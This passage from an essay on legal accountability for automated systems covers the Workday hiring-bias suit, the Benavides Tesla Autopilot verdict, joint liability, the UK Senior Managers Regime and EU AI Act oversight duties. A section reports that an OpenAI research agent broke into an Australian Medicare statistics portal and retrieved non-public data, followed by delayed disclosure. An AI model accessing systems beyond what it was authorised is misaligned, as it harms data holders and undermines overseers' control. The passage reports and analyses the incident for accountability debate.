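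In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this theory go forward but rejected an alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and she relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to discriminate, because his remaining claims concern disparate impact, meaning a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification.

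Workday's reply resembles SCHUFA's. A spokesperson says in ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false* that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" of the process. Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. It based that argument on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) considers the decision's effect.

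The case has grown, but no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue the age claim as a group. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes a June 2026 ruling that also let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants outside the state. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to undo the approval for the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider class actions.

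Workday argues in part that two different companies built the disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. This argument uses the problem of many hands as a reason not to hear the claims together. It may be a fair point about proof, since a feature could exclude older applicants at one employer and not at another. But few people will sue alone over one lost job application, so if the argument succeeds, the share of applicants who bring claims could fall close to zero.

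### Joint liability

When a court finds several people liable, it must also decide how much the victim can collect from each. Joint liability lets her collect the whole loss from any one of them, while the alternative makes each pay only a share.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much this choice can matter. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

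In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put the victims' losses at $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, so the driver, McGee, was responsible for $86.4 million of the $129 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately, but few drivers could pay that much, and under Florida's rule the victims bear any shortfall. Under joint liability, they could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla, which would then have borne the risk that McGee couldn't pay.

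Joint liability also avoids a kind of dilution. When a jury divides liability by percentage, the shares must add up to 100, so adding a third defendant usually lowers what the first two owe. Under joint liability, each defendant owes the whole loss, so adding one gives the victim another person to collect from without reducing what the others owe. The incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to joint liability for the same reason.

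The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending that summer. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

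That argument confuses Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash, which the jury put at 33%, with how badly the company behaved. The share is weak evidence of how bad that behavior was. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous design could deserve punishment even if a careless driver contributed more to a particular death. Whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is for the appeal court to consider.

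Europe's new product liability rules and the General Data Protection Regulation both provide for joint liability. If the benefits agency broke the data protection rules by relying on inaccurate wage records, the claimant could seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss. Every organisation that took part in the same unlawful processing and was responsible for the damage would owe her the full amount. An organisation could avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.

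This can be harsh on someone who did little, such as a small supplier that may have to pay for nearly everything because its larger partner has gone bankrupt. Custers and colleagues prefer liability that follows each party's own duties, including partial ones, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to fix it. The vendor in the benefits example, for instance, could have had a duty to report how common fraud was in its training file. They also suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. Each party would then have to explain its own part instead of pointing at the others. But if liability is only partial, the claimant again loses out when one of them can't pay.

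### Putting a duty on a named person

The first three devices mostly make organisations pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that an "accountability firewall" had protected senior bankers from responsibility for misconduct below them. The UK responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

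Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that area. It can penalise that manager if it proves they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but changed the law before that took effect. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators consulted on making the regime simpler and cheaper to run.

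A failure at TSB shows how the regime applies to a computer system. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many people couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier, and had accepted the supplier's assurances too readily. It didn't accuse him of causing the faults.

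This is close to Thompson's proposal that organisations should designate an overseer in advance, and to the US requirement that brokers' chief executives certify their trading controls every year. At the benefits agency, the statement of responsibilities might read "the fraud model, its cut-off and the conditions in which staff review suspensions". The claimant would have someone to question but would receive no money, because a fine doesn't go to the victim.

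The EU AI Act also requires human oversight, but places the legal duties on the maker of a high-risk system and the organisation using it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits count as high-risk.

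These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems such as the benefits agency's, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The articles cover part of what a reviewer needs but set no minimum time per file. They also make the organisation, rather than the overseer, liable for the Act's fines, which reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone. Each country can decide to what extent public bodies are fined, so a benefits agency might face no fine.

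Some governments only recommend naming an accountable person. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for their AI risks. As guidance, it creates no statement of responsibilities for a regulator to enforce.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Naming someone to answer questions doesn't make anyone liable. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had fewer safeguards than the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline up to September from documents tabled in parliament.

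| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
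| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review of the incident |

OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

Kwon began with an apology, telling the inquiry, "We should have handled our responsibilities better" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and he agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

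OpenAI had given an account to people who could question it, which is a large part of accountability. But the inquiry could not impose a penalty or order compensation, and much of what it heard depended on OpenAI's own review. Kwon apologized and accepted that the company had handled its role badly, but this did not amount to admitting that it had broken a law.

OpenAI may face no liability. Police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the only available report of their position. The article also states that the agent broke no current law. When a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare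 breach* (2026).

The review behind the 18 recommendations suggested an offence of failing to prevent harm, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. Prosecutors could then examine the company's precautions instead of looking for an employee who intended the break-in. For now, the offence is one of several options. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that they can choose whether to report such breaches, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 (Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

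In *Moffatt*, by contrast, Air Canada had to pay but gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A claimant who wants both money and an explanation may need two separate procedures.

### Three objections

Businesses often argue that strict rules will discourage useful systems. Custers and colleagues accept that their proposal might have this effect, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has urged the court in *Benavides* not to make carmakers adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. This is a serious objection. Suppose a driving system would prevent 200 deaths a year and cause 100 others. If its maker must pay for all 100 and can't charge customers for preventing the 200, it may never sell the system, and 100 more people would die each year than if it had.

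Whether liability discourages useful systems depends largely on whether makers can charge for the benefit. Customers may pay more for a safer car, especially if it lowers their insurance premiums. The EU rules also make companies pay only for defects, so the maker of a well-designed system that causes some harm isn't necessarily liable. Some systems should be discouraged. By the manager's own values, the benefits agency's model did ten times as much harm as suspending nobody, and having to pay for that harm would have given the agency a good reason to switch it off. Without measurements of how AI developers respond to such rules, it is hard to know how many useful systems the rules would prevent.

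Compensation alone doesn't identify wrongdoing. An organisation can pay everyone it harms, treat the payments as a cost of business and never ask whether it should have acted differently. That is a good reason to keep examining its conduct after it pays. But the claimant needs her rent whether or not anyone is at fault, and making her wait until the moral question is settled would add to the harm. Courts can also award compensation and judge wrongdoing in the same case. Moffatt's award rested on a finding of carelessness, and the jury in *Benavides* separately considered whether Tesla deserved punishment.

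The named person may become a scapegoat. Porter and colleagues argue that having a role is not enough to justify punishment, and that punishing someone who met none of the other conditions is scapegoating. An organisation could give a junior executive the title "head of AI risk" but no budget, then dismiss them after the first disaster.

The Senior Managers Regime partly addresses this, because the regulator must show what the manager should reasonably have done. Abarca was senior enough to question the supplier, whereas the caseworker with sixty files an hour could change almost nothing. The protection depends on the regulator's judgement of what was reasonable, which hindsight can distort. Managers may also protect themselves by collecting reassuring documents instead of asking difficult questions. The regulator should therefore check that managers can stop the system before approving them.

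### Before and after the harm

The claimant would have preferred seven weeks of income to compensation a year later, and no payment could bring Benavides back. An execution boundary can prevent such losses, which is its main advantage over all four legal devices. It also works when the victim never learns what happened or can't afford to sue.

A hard execution boundary works only if someone has anticipated the kind of action to block. Liability can cover harms that nobody listed in advance, and it can apply to people who have no contact with the boundary, such as a vendor who gives a misleading accuracy figure. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes asking which accountability mechanisms would grow if an organisation used its system a hundred times as much. A default-block would still stop every unreviewed suspension, but the queue would become enormous. Individual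 lawsuits would fall behind too, because courts would not hear a hundred times as many cases, unless claimants could sue together or receive compensation automatically.

Liability and execution boundaries can also support each other. A boundary's records would help a claimant prove what happened, and an organisation that may have to pay for its mistakes has a reason to install a boundary and employ enough reviewers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains something close to a legal execution boundary. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can make exceptions for policing and border control.

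How well they fit together depends on the kind of liability. If an organisation pays only when it has been careless, a signed approval is useful evidence that it took care, so it has a reason to collect signatures whether or not anyone reads the files. The agency theory in *Mobley* may create a similar temptation, because a vendor looks less like a decision-maker if someone at the customer clicks "reject". Under strict liability, a signature doesn't reduce what the organisation owes. The organisation saves money only if the reviewer catches the mistake, so it has a reason to give the reviewer the wage record and enough time to read it.
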